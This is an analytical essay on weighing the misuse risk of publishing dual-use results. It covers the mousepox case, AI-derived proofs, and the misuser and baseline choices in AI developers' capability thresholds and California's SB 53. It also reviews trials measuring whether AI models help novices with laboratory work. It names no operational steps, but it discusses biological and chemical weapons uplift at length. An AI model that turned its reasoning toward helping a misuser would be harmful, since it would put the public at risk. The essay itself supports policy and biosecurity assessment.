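The Livermore physicists listed among their advantages the knowledge that a bomb could be built, and the Smyth rules likewise allowed for what scientists could deduce once they knew the project had succeeded. An article from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, calls the revelation of this fact "the great disclosure" of August 1945. Scientists in many countries already understood the basic principles. After Hiroshima, any great industrial country with the right talent could eventually make a bomb.

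*Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a guide for US classifiers, describes several ways that disclosure can help an adversary without revealing any details. It can show that a field is worth looking at, that a particular thing can be done, or by what principle it works. The guide cites a 1977 estimate that an adversary who knew the successful technical approach could develop a type of warhead for about $2 million, compared with the roughly $10 million it had cost the United States. This is a single estimate for one weapon, and the guide does not explain how it was reached. Still, it suggests that a short description of an approach can remove most of the development cost, although the remaining cost is substantial.

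Anyone estimating how hard a result is to derive should therefore state whether the estimate applies before or after the announcement. If another group reproduces a published result in a month, that shows how hard it is to derive once people know it can be found. It was probably harder before publication. The same applies when authors announce a finding but withhold the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint announcement about weaknesses in cryptography.

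### The mousepox dispute

In 2001 Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and other Australian researchers published a paper on a modified mousepox virus. They had been looking for a way to control mouse populations, and they found that the virus killed even mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, the paper raised fears that someone could make a smallpox virus that escaped the vaccine. Two scientists from the same institution, Müllbacher and Lobigs, replied that the result could have been predicted. According to Lewis and colleagues, the two scientists concluded that the team should not have attempted the work.

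The result surprised the researchers, although they had considered it possible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, they told the committees reviewing their proposal that the modified virus might kill the mice, but that this was unlikely because mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant to mousepox. The committees raised no concerns beyond routine containment. Jackson later pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus.

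So the authors had the right question and much of the relevant evidence, and they still expected the wrong result. "Could have been predicted" is true if it means that a specialist could have named the outcome as a possibility, but it is much less clear that most specialists would have expected it. Müllbacher and Lobigs wrote after the experiment, when it was obvious which earlier papers mattered and which reassuring facts did not. They may still have been right, since researchers with a different background could have weighed the evidence better. A prediction written down before the experiment would have been more convincing.

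A paper can save a misuser most of the experimental work even if he could have derived the idea it reports from public information. Suppose he has derived ten ideas that look equally plausible, but only one works. If he tests them one at a time, he can expect to run five or six experiments to find it. A paper that reports which idea works lets him skip the failed ones.

Müllbacher and Lobigs argued against doing the experiment because its result was predictable, while people who defend publication cite the same predictability as a reason to print the result. If the result was predictable, why did the laboratory need to run the experiment? The usual answer is that predicting a result is not the same as knowing it. This is a good answer, but it applies equally to a misuser, who could also go from predicting the result to knowing it by reading the paper.

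The main case for publishing also did not depend on the result being easy to predict. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government was largely persuaded by the concern that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous it could be. This is a reason to publish only if competent scientists might fail to foresee the result. Someone who also claims that misusers could have worked it out has to explain why they would see what scientists would miss. One possible explanation is that a misuser would be looking for harmful effects and most scientists would not. But then the scientists' need for a warning is little evidence of what a misuser would know, and the claim that he already had the result needs separate evidence.

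According to the Federation of American Scientists, a spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, thought it important to make scientists aware of what their discoveries could do, but said that this inevitably risked bringing the possibilities to the attention of the unscrupulous. The paper might therefore give a misuser the idea of looking for the result, as well as the result itself.

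### How AI changes the cost

AI has made some results much easier to derive, most visibly in mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that it was hard to tell whether answers to such problems were correct without expert review, so even a derivation on paper could take a lot of work to check.

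By August OpenAI was reporting progress on much harder problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems and put the cost of the tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests that this was the total for all ten, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took it to be the cost of each. Even $2,000 per problem would be less than many universities spend on sending a mathematician to a conference. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve.

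A larger release in October gave a better idea of this. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of results, from an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time on average. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, which removes much of the need for expert review. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could have problems.

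A successful attempt takes three hours, but a person who doesn't know in advance which problems the model can solve also has to spend time on failed attempts. Suppose that each family answers one problem, that OpenAI posted all its successes, and that failed attempts took as long as successful ones. Then 4,000 attempts at three hours each produced 372 successes, or about 32 hours per success. Under these rough assumptions, someone with the same model who knew that a problem had been solved could go straight to it and spend three hours instead of 32, even without seeing the proof.

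The case for secrecy is weaker when a result takes little time or money to derive. If a rival can repeat a result over a weekend, withholding it delays the rival by two days and denies the result to everyone else. This applies to dual-use work as well as to pure mathematics. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using its model Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography. Most individuals could not afford that, but a successful criminal group could, and the sum is trivial for a government.

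Even an outsider with enough money can't use a model that isn't for sale. According to Constantin, an advisory group of mathematicians warned in September that private models could create a "two-tier system" in which AI companies outpace everyone else. So when a company uses its best internal model to show that a result is easy to derive, it shows only that the company itself can derive it easily. The difficulty for an outsider depends on which models the outsider can use, whether those models would refuse to help, and how soon better ones will come out.

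Any such estimate goes out of date quickly. Tolman's committee expected its criteria to change in importance as general knowledge grew. START, a consortium of terrorism researchers, argues that nobody can reliably predict technological advances in biology, so estimates of how dangerous a publication is may turn out to be wrong. An author who writes that a result would take a specialist a year to derive should date the estimate and say which AI tools the specialist has.

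When results are easier to derive, someone who has one published result is also more likely to derive the others a harmful project needs. Suppose a project needs two results that a person lacks, and the person has an independent chance *d* of deriving each. If neither is public, the chance of getting both is *d*². Publishing one raises that chance to *d*, an increase of *d* − *d*², or *d*(1 − *d*).

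When derivation is hard and *d* is 5%, publishing one result adds just under five percentage points to the chance of having both. When *d* is 50%, it adds 25 points, and when *d* is 95%, it again adds just under five. So as AI improves, publishing one of two results needed for misuse first becomes more harmful, because readers are more likely to derive the other, and later becomes less harmful, because they could have derived the published one anyway. If five results are missing instead of two, the harm peaks later, when *d* is 80%.

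So "AI can derive it now" is a weaker defence of publishing than it sounds. It is a good defence when everybody who might misuse the result is nearly certain to be able to derive it. If AI has only made derivation much easier, that may be a reason for more care. The chance of deriving the result also varies between people, and might be near 95% for a well-funded laboratory when it is still near 5% for an amateur.

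### From proofs to laboratory work

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, and attempts to derive a result take fewer resources there than in laboratory science. A proof is the whole result, so nothing remains to be done once a computer has checked it. A failed attempt uses some computing time but no materials, and the person trying learns quickly that it has failed, at least when the proof is in Lean.

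A laboratory experiment may fail because the idea was wrong or because somebody made a mistake at the bench. Telling these apart takes tacit knowledge, which a text-based derivation doesn't supply. Frank made a similar point about nuclear weapons when he briefed officials on the Nth Country Experiment. After the war, many people had believed that the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. Frank granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said that most technical people would think knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer.

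OpenAI also gave its model the problems. The 722 manuscripts are strong evidence that AI can answer stated mathematical questions cheaply, but much weaker evidence that it would pick out a dangerous question nobody had asked. This distinction may matter less in biology, because researchers can have the right question and still need an experiment to answer it, as the mousepox case shows. An AI model might have given Jackson and Ramshaw a better estimate of the likely result, but they would still have had to infect some mice to be sure.

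If AI makes hypotheses easy to generate while experiments stay slow and expensive, experimental results will account for more of what a misuser gains from a publication. Anyone with a good model could produce a hundred plausible ideas in an afternoon, so a paper reporting that one of them worked would help a misuser more than it would have when ideas were scarce. An editor who hears that AI could have predicted a laboratory result should therefore ask how many other results it would have predicted with the same confidence, and how many of those were wrong.

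## Choosing the misuser and the baseline for comparison

How likely someone is to already have a result or derive it depends on who they are and what tools they have. Assessors have to specify both before estimating uplift, and those who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same paper.

Suppose a journal is considering a paper on a dangerous laboratory technique. The table below applies the uplift formula, (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)*g*, to three possible misusers, using invented numbers.

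| Misuser | Chance of already having the result (*a*) | Chance of deriving it in time (*d*) | Gain from having it (*g*) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 1 | makes no difference | 0.3 | 0 |
| Trained individual | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Novice | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.00049 |

The state laboratory could do more with the technique than anyone else, but it gains nothing from the paper because it already has the result. The novice almost certainly lacks the result and would never derive it, but the paper raises his chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points because he can't carry out the technique. The trained individual's chance rises by almost three percentage points. An editor who considered only the state laboratory or only the novice would therefore see little or no reason to hold the paper back.

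With these figures, 57 novices add about as many expected successes as one trained individual. The number of people in each group who would try is usually harder to estimate than any figure in the table.

The state laboratory's zero uplift is also less likely to change than the novice's near-zero uplift. The laboratory will still have the result, but the novice might acquire the skill he lacks or find a tool that makes up for it. Suppose everyone gets access to a capable AI model. The novice's chance of deriving the result rises to 0.3, and his gain from having it rises to 0.01, because the model can help him with some of the work. The paper's uplift for him is now 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.007, which is fourteen times what it was. The trained individual needs less help, so his *g* stays the same, but with the model his chance of deriving the result rises to 0.9. His uplift falls to 0.7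 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0035, so the novice now gains twice as much from the paper as he does. Experiments are needed to establish how far AI makes up for missing skill, but an assessor who leaves AI out of the baseline may misjudge which of them gains more from the paper.

Few real misusers fit one row exactly. A group of novices with money can hire a graduate, and the assessor should then judge the group by its combined skills. A state can have a large weapons programme and still lack a particular result. "Terrorists" or "a hostile state" is therefore too vague, and an assessor needs to specify the misuser's training, money, time and helpers.

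### How AI developers define uplift

AI companies make the same choices when they set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was replacing its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. But OpenAI still used the framework to assess its new model, Astra, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

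All three companies have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the wording of OpenAI's.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High capability | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
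| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Ability to "significantly help" them make or obtain, and then use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | "a well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Enough to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds | "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" |
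| Google DeepMind: uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | "a baseline without generative AI" |

OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant technical background, so is closer to the trained individual in the earlier example than to the novice there. Anthropic's threshold similarly concerns people with undergraduate degrees. Both companies therefore focus on roughly the people Shevlane and Dafoe expected a publication to help most, those who can apply a result but would not have discovered it. Finding no uplift among people with no scientific training would be weak evidence of whether a model had reached either threshold.

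Anthropic's choice of misuser has changed. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Its current policy describes a well-resourced team, and Anthropic says it is focusing on teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. The change matters because a state programme may already employ specialists whom a private team would struggle to recruit. A model that replaces such a specialist could help the private team a lot and the state very little.

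Google DeepMind's choice of misuser also affects how well it protects a model from theft. The company recommends moderate security for models that reach its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, partly because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it from a well-defended company. This is sensible, but it assumes that a more capable thief would not pass the model on.

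None of these definitions puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly". Google DeepMind comes closest to a measurable quantity by asking about additional expected harm, which depends on both the severity and likelihood of harm. But in a report on Gemini 3 Pro, it called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical or experimental data. It based them on public literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own specialists' judgement.

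Given this uncertainty, OpenAI sometimes applies safeguards before it has proof of danger. When it released ChatGPT agent, it treated the model as High capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When it later launched the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI reported that it was treating all three models as High in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity. Journals tend to publish when they lack such proof, as the academy did with the milk paper.

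A threshold can also be defined without a comparison. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical threshold that depends only on what the model can do. A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI concluded that Astra met this threshold, and Astra would have met it even if intelligence agencies could already do the same. Such a threshold makes sense for a model that can carry out an attack itself, since the danger no longer depends on how much a particular person learns from it. When deciding whether to release the model, a company might still argue that people could already carry out such attacks.

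### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline stays the same from one assessment to the next. OpenAI's fixed baseline is the tools available in 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT came out. A moving baseline includes whatever people can use at the time of the assessment, so it rises as tools improve.

Suppose a trained individual has a 1% chance of causing some harm with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with the best AI model now available, and a 4.5% chance with a new model. The new model's uplift is 3.5 percentage points against the fixed baseline and half a point against the moving one. The first figure includes the effect of all AI models released since 2021, while the second includes only what the new model adds.

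OpenAI's fixed baseline prevents the company from using its earlier models to excuse its later ones. If it compared each model only with the one before, it could go from a harmless model to a very dangerous one without ever finding a large increase in risk. But the comparison with a fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. By 2030, a mediocre model could still give a novice much more help than the tools of 2021 did, even if a dozen free alternatives would each help him more.

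OpenAI's baseline is also artificial because it assumes "unlimited access." Many real people in 2021 had far less access, so the comparison may understate how much a model helps them.

Anyone using a fixed baseline also needs to specify what is fixed. Suppose a scientist publishes a dangerous method in 2026 and an AI model repeats it to a user. Someone limited to the tools and papers of 2021 would not have had the method, so repeating it could count as help from the model. But if only the tools are fixed, the user could have read the new paper, and the model has added at most some convenience and explanation. OpenAI's definition mentions tools but leaves open whether later papers are part of the baseline.

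Google DeepMind does not specify a year for its baseline, so an assessor could read it as today's world without generative AI. That baseline would include new scientific literature as it is published but still exclude generative AI tools. This suits a question about the effect of AI, but such a world is increasingly hard to observe because people use AI to search, translate and read.

The companies use moving baselines when they decide whether to release a model. Google DeepMind uses the baseline without generative AI to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. When it then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider other publicly available models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. In one passage it specifies that the other model must come from outside Google, so under that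 passage the company could not cite its own previous release.

That reasoning is correct about the effect of a single release, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others. It can also go out of date, because a company that offers a model only through its own website can later withdraw it or add safeguards. A model whose weights are public stays available because people will have made copies. Comparing a new model with an open one is therefore safer than comparing it with one that its owner might soon restrict.

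Anthropic puts more conditions on this argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis. In its case, the argument is that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. It promises to report its models' absolute risk as well, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also set out how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation.

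An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The company now says that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It publishes recommendations for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them if others don't. Shevlane and Dafoe object when laboratories use the same reasoning to justify publishing. A common rule becomes less likely if each company waits for the others.

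### California's exclusion for public information

California lawmakers chose another kind of baseline in SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI models. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These are, roughly, risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Such an incident might involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

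The definition excludes risks from information in a model's output that the public can get in a substantially similar form from another source. That source can't be a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model of the kind that underlies chatbots, so a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The baseline leaves out AI, as in Google DeepMind's definition, but it grows with the public literature, because each new paper on a dangerous subject can add to the information the exclusion covers.

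The first argument for such a rule is fairness to AI developers and their users. A model that explains how vaccines work, or repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, does much the same as a library. Without some exclusion, a cautious developer might refuse to answer ordinary students' questions because a very small number of people could misuse the answers. Developers can also apply the rule by searching for an earlier source, whereas they can't easily measure how a stranger would have done without the model. Finally, the rule is consistent with the export rules, which don't restrict most published information.

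The main objection is that the exclusion doesn't specify a misuser, so a result described in an obscure journal might satisfy it even if only a specialist could have found and followed the article. For the trained individual in the first example, *a* was 0.3, so a model that supplied the result on request could provide real uplift with information that was already public.

How much a developer can exclude also depends on whether "substantially similar" applies to single sentences or to whole conversations. Suppose a user asks a model twenty questions about a project, and a different public source answers each of them. No source contains the whole conversation, in which the model chose the relevant facts, explained them at the user's level and corrected his mistakes. The developer could exclude nearly all of the conversation by comparing single sentences, but much less by comparing it as a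 whole. The second reading seems better, because the law is concerned with expert-level assistance, and experts help largely by choosing, explaining and correcting.

AI-written material on the open web makes the exclusion harder to apply. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, it is unclear whether the website counts as a source other than a foundation model. A developer might count it because anyone can read the page without using AI, but then a model's output could become exempt because an earlier model had produced something similar. That would undermine the reason for excluding foundation models.

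The exclusion covers information, so it would not obviously cover a model that broke into a computer system by itself, even if every technique it used was in a textbook. It also affects only what counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and does not establish that a release is harmless. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its own policy and deals with SB 53's definition in a separate document.

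### Many small increases

Suppose a harmful project would take someone 100 weeks, and ten papers are published in turn, each cutting the remaining work by 5%. The first paper leaves 95 weeks of work, the second about 90 and the tenth about 60, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.599. Together the papers save about 40 weeks, but none of them saves more than five. The tenth saves only about three, because it takes 5% off a smaller remainder.

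If journals refused any paper that cut the work by 10% or more, all ten papers would pass against a moving baseline. Against a fixed baseline of 100 weeks, the first two would pass because together they cut the work by just under 10%, but the third would bring the total to 14% and fail. Google DeepMind and OpenAI avoid the problem of a moving baseline at their thresholds by leaving recent AI tools out of the comparison. An editor who asks only what a paper adds to the existing literature does not avoid it.

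The 5% figure is a simplification. If two papers solve the same problem, the second may save no time, but a paper that removes the main obstacle can make all the others more useful. A series of papers could therefore save a misuser much less or much more than 40 weeks.

The argument for the moving baseline is that it measures what the decision-maker can change. By the time the tenth paper arrives, the first nine are in print and the project takes 63 weeks. Refusing the tenth would keep it at 63 weeks instead of 60. If the tenth editor were wrongly told that her decision makes a difference of 40 weeks, she could suppress a useful paper to prevent a reduction of three. It would also be odd to blame the third author for crossing a limit when the first two papers did as much to reach it.

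Saving three weeks can still determine whether some people finish. Someone able to spend 62 weeks on the project could not finish it after nine papers but could after ten. Someone with 80 weeks became able to finish with the fifth paper, and someone with 50 still can't. An editor can't know how much time each possible misuser has, so she has to consider how many more people are likely to be able to finish because of a small saving. A moving baseline can capture this if she measures the change in people's chances of success and not only the percentage of work saved.

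The defence is weaker when one person or organisation controls the whole series. A laboratory that plans all ten papers can decide whether to publish the series before it publishes the first. Measured against the moving baseline, each paper saves a misuser five weeks or less, but the laboratory is deciding about a series that saves 40 weeks. The same applies to an AI company that expects to release ten models over several years. Two rival companies can produce a similar result without planning it, if each releases a model slightly more capable than the other's and points out that it has added only a little.

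A moving baseline measures what a decision will change, which is what an editor with one manuscript needs to know. A fixed baseline measures how much easier a harm has become since a given date. It suits a funder, a government or a company planning a series of releases, because each of them can influence what comes next.

An editor who finds that a paper adds little can reasonably publish it and still report that the combined effect of published papers has become worrying. If published work has cut the effort needed for a harmful project by 40%, a government might do more good by tightening control of the materials or equipment the project still requires than an editor would by refusing the next paper.

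## Testing how much information helps a would-be misuser

Some people who defend publishing a dangerous result accept that a misuser might not have found it alone. They say that having it would do him little good because he lacks the skill to use it. In terms of the uplift formula, they are claiming that *g*, the gain from having the result, is close to zero. The evidence comes partly from the history of weapons programmes and partly from recent experiments on how much AI models help people with scientific tasks.

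### Skills that papers don't convey

A cookery book can say to knead dough until it is elastic, but a beginner has to handle a few doughs to know when to stop. This kind of practical skill is called tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie contrast it with explicit knowledge, which is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". Anyone can copy explicit knowledge and send it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so people usually learn it by working with someone who has it.

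*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi gave the example of the wartime bomb project, whose physicists at first expected that producing the nuclear material would be the hard part and turning it into a bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

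MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented", in an important though qualified sense, if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors. The reports would still be in the archives, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to reinvent much of what the designers had known. They would still have a head start because, like the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, they would know that a bomb was possible.

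Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made a similar case about biological weapons. Her *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) drew on studies of past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. For a later book she interviewed former weapons scientists from both countries. According to the SAU Tech bookstore's description of that book, living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to handling, so they behave unpredictably and the people working with them need more specialised knowledge. She regards the lack of such knowledge as the greatest barrier to making these weapons. Much of this knowledge is hard to get from a paper, so its importance is not a strong reason to restrict papers. According to George Mason University (2024), many of the difficulties she describes concern how scientists share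 their practices and learn from one another.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop biological and chemical weapons. Its biological programme failed, but it killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with the nerve agent sarin. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the difficulties the cult ran into. Its sources included senior members of the cult, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained person making a chemical weapon can "follow the recipe", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

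One organisation therefore failed in one field and succeeded in another. Different members ran the two programmes, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that how much written information helps a misuser depends on the field. Software differs from biology even more, because a working program does the same thing for whoever runs it. An editor therefore shouldn't rely on the history of biological weapons for reassurance about a paper that comes with code for breaking encryption.

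### Whether past failures predict future ones

There are too few cases to estimate a reliable failure rate. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts Aum's failed programme as one of only two known attempts by a group or individual outside government to make and spread weapons of this type. The other attempt succeeded in 2001, when anthrax mailed to American news organisations and politicians killed five people.

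Bleek also concluded that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would give a group about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Persistence helps much less if every attempt fails for lack of the same skill, but a group that keeps trying has time to learn.

Later groups may also have better instruction. Aum's members could not watch thousands of free laboratory videos or show an AI model a photograph of a failed experiment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the tacit-knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that people need new expertise to solve. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that inexperience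 is a weak defence because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that people who work on biosecurity therefore risk relying on it too heavily.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different tasks in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied states that wanted reliable weapons, while Jia and colleagues consider the easiest task a lone misuser might attempt, so both could be right. But experienced scientists may also have forgotten how hard the basics once were, and former weapons scientists may overrate skills that took them decades to acquire. Experiments with beginners are therefore needed to find out what they can do.

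### How a trial measures uplift

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI model would help people defeat hotel door locks. They can't ask participants to break into hotels, so they use a practice lock instead. They recruit 200 people and randomly assign each to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, such as patience.

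The researchers decide beforehand what counts as success, such as opening the lock within a week. A judge who doesn't know which group each person belongs to checks the results. The difference between the groups is an estimate of counterfactual uplift, which is how much the model helps beyond what people can do with the internet alone.

Suppose 10 of the 100 people with only the internet open the lock, compared with 15 of the 100 who also have the model. The risk ratio, the second success rate divided by the first, is 1.5. But chance could explain the five extra successes. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would include the true value in about 95 of every 100 such trials. Here the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points.

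Because this interval includes zero, the researchers would report "no statistically significant difference". But it also includes a rise of 14 points, which would more than double the success rate, so the trial does not establish whether the model makes a difference. To show that the model gives little help, the researchers would have to state in advance how much counts as little, perhaps three points, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall below that.

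It is also hard to keep the internet-only control group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these studies, notes that search engines now include AI and that AI-written text is spreading across the web. Participants can also use a chatbot at home. If the control group gets help from AI, the study will usually underestimate the difference AI makes.

### The trials of 2024

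The early trials tested models that are now long out of date, and they assessed answers and plans rather than practical work. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI's trial of 100 participants compared people using GPT-4 and the internet with people using the internet alone, and found at most a mild increase in accuracy, which was not significant. The research organisation RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

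RAND's study had only 15 teams and a *p*-value of 0.64, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as RAND's about 64% of the time. With so few teams, though, even a fairly large effect could have failed to reach statistical significance. Anthropic's trial in the same year as RAND's, with 30 experts in three groups, also found no significant uplift from its Claude 3 model.

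As of 2024, no controlled trial had found significant uplift, but trials had not ruled uplift out.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do experiments. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, so many knew some biology even though they were new to laboratory work.

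The researchers randomly gave 76 people access to the internet alone and 77 access to the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used to deliver genes in gene therapy. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

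The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering people's chances of success or more than doubling them.

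The interval is so wide because so few people in either group finished. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit:

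| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | No significant difference |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | Just short of significance (*p* = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | Significant (*p* = 0.025) |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | Success 1.42 times as likely with AI (range 0.74 to 2.62) |

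People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

These results are weaker evidence than the main result would have been in a larger trial. The figures for regular attenders leave out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the two groups may no longer be comparable despite random assignment. A trial that measures many outcomes is also likely to find a statistically significant one by chance. Hong and colleagues devised the estimate of 1.42 after they knew how few people had finished, and its uncertainty range includes the possibility of no benefit. Still, the results mostly point the same way, and the statistical model used in the trial gave a probability of about 85% that there was some benefit on a typical task.

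Whether a 1.42-fold increase in the chance of success is modest depends on the starting chance. It would raise a 1% chance to 1.4%, and a 50% chance to 71%. An assessor can't work out from the ratio alone how many extra people would succeed.

### Why the models didn't help more

Tacit knowledge is one explanation. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills like sterile technique better by watching than by reading. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

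The internet-only group's results also suggest that beginners can learn some laboratory skills. More than half of that group grew cells successfully, though Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Public material, including video, evidently taught many of them enough to do it. A good video in a publication can convey some of the skill that a written method leaves out, and an editor who asks only about the paper's text might overlook that.

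The novices were held back by the models' mistakes as well as by a lack of tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Participants who asked for help with assembling DNA often received such advice. They ordered materials sooner than the internet-only group did, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Better advice may not get a novice through every experiment, but it removes one reason the 2025 group struggled.

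The trial was also easier than real misuse in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials and never had to combine the tasks into a single project. But they could not ask another person for help, study outside the sessions or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined misuser could do.

### At the computer and on paper

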